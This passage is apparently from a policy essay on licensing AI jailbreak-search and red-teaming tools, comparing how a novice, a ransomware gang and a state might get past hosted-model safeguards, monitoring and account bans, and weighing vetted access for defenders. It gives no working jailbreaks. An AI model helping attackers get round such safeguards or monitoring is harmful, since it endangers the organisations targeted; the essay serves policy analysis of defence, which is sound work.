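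Some of the conditions sensibly guard against the ways criminals got Cobalt Strike. Approved users may not resell their access or pass it to customers. Individual accounts have needed hardware security keys since September 2026, so a stolen password is not enough. Organisations using GPT-6 Cyber through OpenAI's programming interface have to connect from an approved network address. OpenAI has also committed $1 billion to subsidised access, training and support for defenders of essential services (OpenAI's *Daybreak for Frontline Defenders*). The money will help a hospital that can't afford the service more than a researcher who isn't eligible for it.

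Daybreak is for testing computer systems that the user owns or has permission to test. Approval doesn't by itself permit anyone to attack OpenAI's safeguards, so jailbreak testers would need a separate agreement. Under the penalties that Google DeepMind's paper suggests, an independent tester without such an agreement would look the same as an attacker. Few university groups could expect the exemption from bans that the UK AI Security Institute had.

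### A novice, a criminal group and a state

The effect of these controls depends on the attacker. Suppose a novice, a ransomware gang and a state intelligence agency all want a well-defended hosted model to help them break into a company's network.

Restricting search tools could hinder novices, who can't write one unaided, but they don't need one if a jailbreak from a forum works or a weakly protected open model such as DeepSeek-V4-Pro can do the job. Provider controls are more likely to matter. Having to show identification and losing a paid account may make a curious or impulsive person give up. Others will switch to an open model, but novices lose more than experts by switching because novices can't correct the model's mistakes.

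The gang has more money but watches its costs. Litvak says criminal groups have fewer resources than states, which gives them a reason to use publicly available tools instead of building their own. If only vetted buyers could get a jailbreak-search tool, these groups would look for a cracked copy or a free substitute, as they did with Cobalt Strike.

Account costs of $165,000 might deter a small gang. A large gang expecting a ransom of several million dollars could pay, and a specialist could recover the cost by selling the same jailbreak to ten gangs for $16,500 each. But heavier use would probably lead the host to notice the jailbreak sooner, and a gang also has to avoid losing its accounts halfway through an intrusion. For gangs that can afford the jailbreak, continued monitoring after the search may matter more than the cost of the search.

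None of the five designs would keep a capable state out for long, because it can write its own tool, run it on its own hardware, and set up a company with real employees to pass an identity check. Monitoring might still expose one of its operations, and repeated bans would slow it down. It could also use an open-weight model or one from its own industry, though either would be some months behind the leading models.

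Governments without that expertise have to buy, as Hacking Team's customers did. Vetted sale or an export listing could stop a purchase if the supplier were in a country that enforced the rules. At present, these governments could also hire someone to adapt PyRIT.

### The argument for licensing

Supporters of licensing can argue that many people who might misuse a tool won't go to much trouble to get it. The National Crime Agency says illegal copies of Cobalt Strike let people with little or no technical expertise launch damaging attacks. If easy access has that effect, making access harder should prevent some attacks, even if it doesn't stop skilled groups or a determined state. Critics of free publication add that it spares attackers the cost of developing their own tools.

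Licensing would also create records of who bought a tool, which investigators can ask for. A seller that gives each customer a slightly different copy can trace a leaked one to its buyer. Cobalt Strike's history suggests that the legal right to act against unlicensed copies can be useful years after vetting has failed.

The third argument is that a licence could help defenders. Model hosts now have to guess from a prompt whether the user is a tester or an attacker, and they often refuse both. A licence that several hosts accepted would let testers prove their status once, instead of applying to each company under different rules. That could make the paperwork worthwhile for a small testing firm.

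The argument that restricting access would reduce casual misuse is weakest for tools people already have. A novice who can't get PyRIT may hardly notice, because similar tools are available. The argument is stronger for an unpublished tool that made strong hosted models easy to break, because a novice would have no equivalent to use instead.

Licence records are similarly limited because they list only the people who applied, so they would miss attackers who used a free or home-made tool. The model's host already has a record of the queries, which is better evidence of misuse than a list of mostly innocent customers. A licence register would help mainly when a privately sold tool leaked.

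The most attractive part of the case for licences is the exemption for vetted defenders, but defenders can be given access without banning the tools for everyone else. Model hosts could agree on a common way to verify testers and give each of them suitable access, while PyRIT stayed free to download. The hosts would also have to accept testers who don't work for a large organisation. Otherwise the scheme would mainly serve companies that can already afford to hire testers, and independent researchers would keep using the same open models as attackers.
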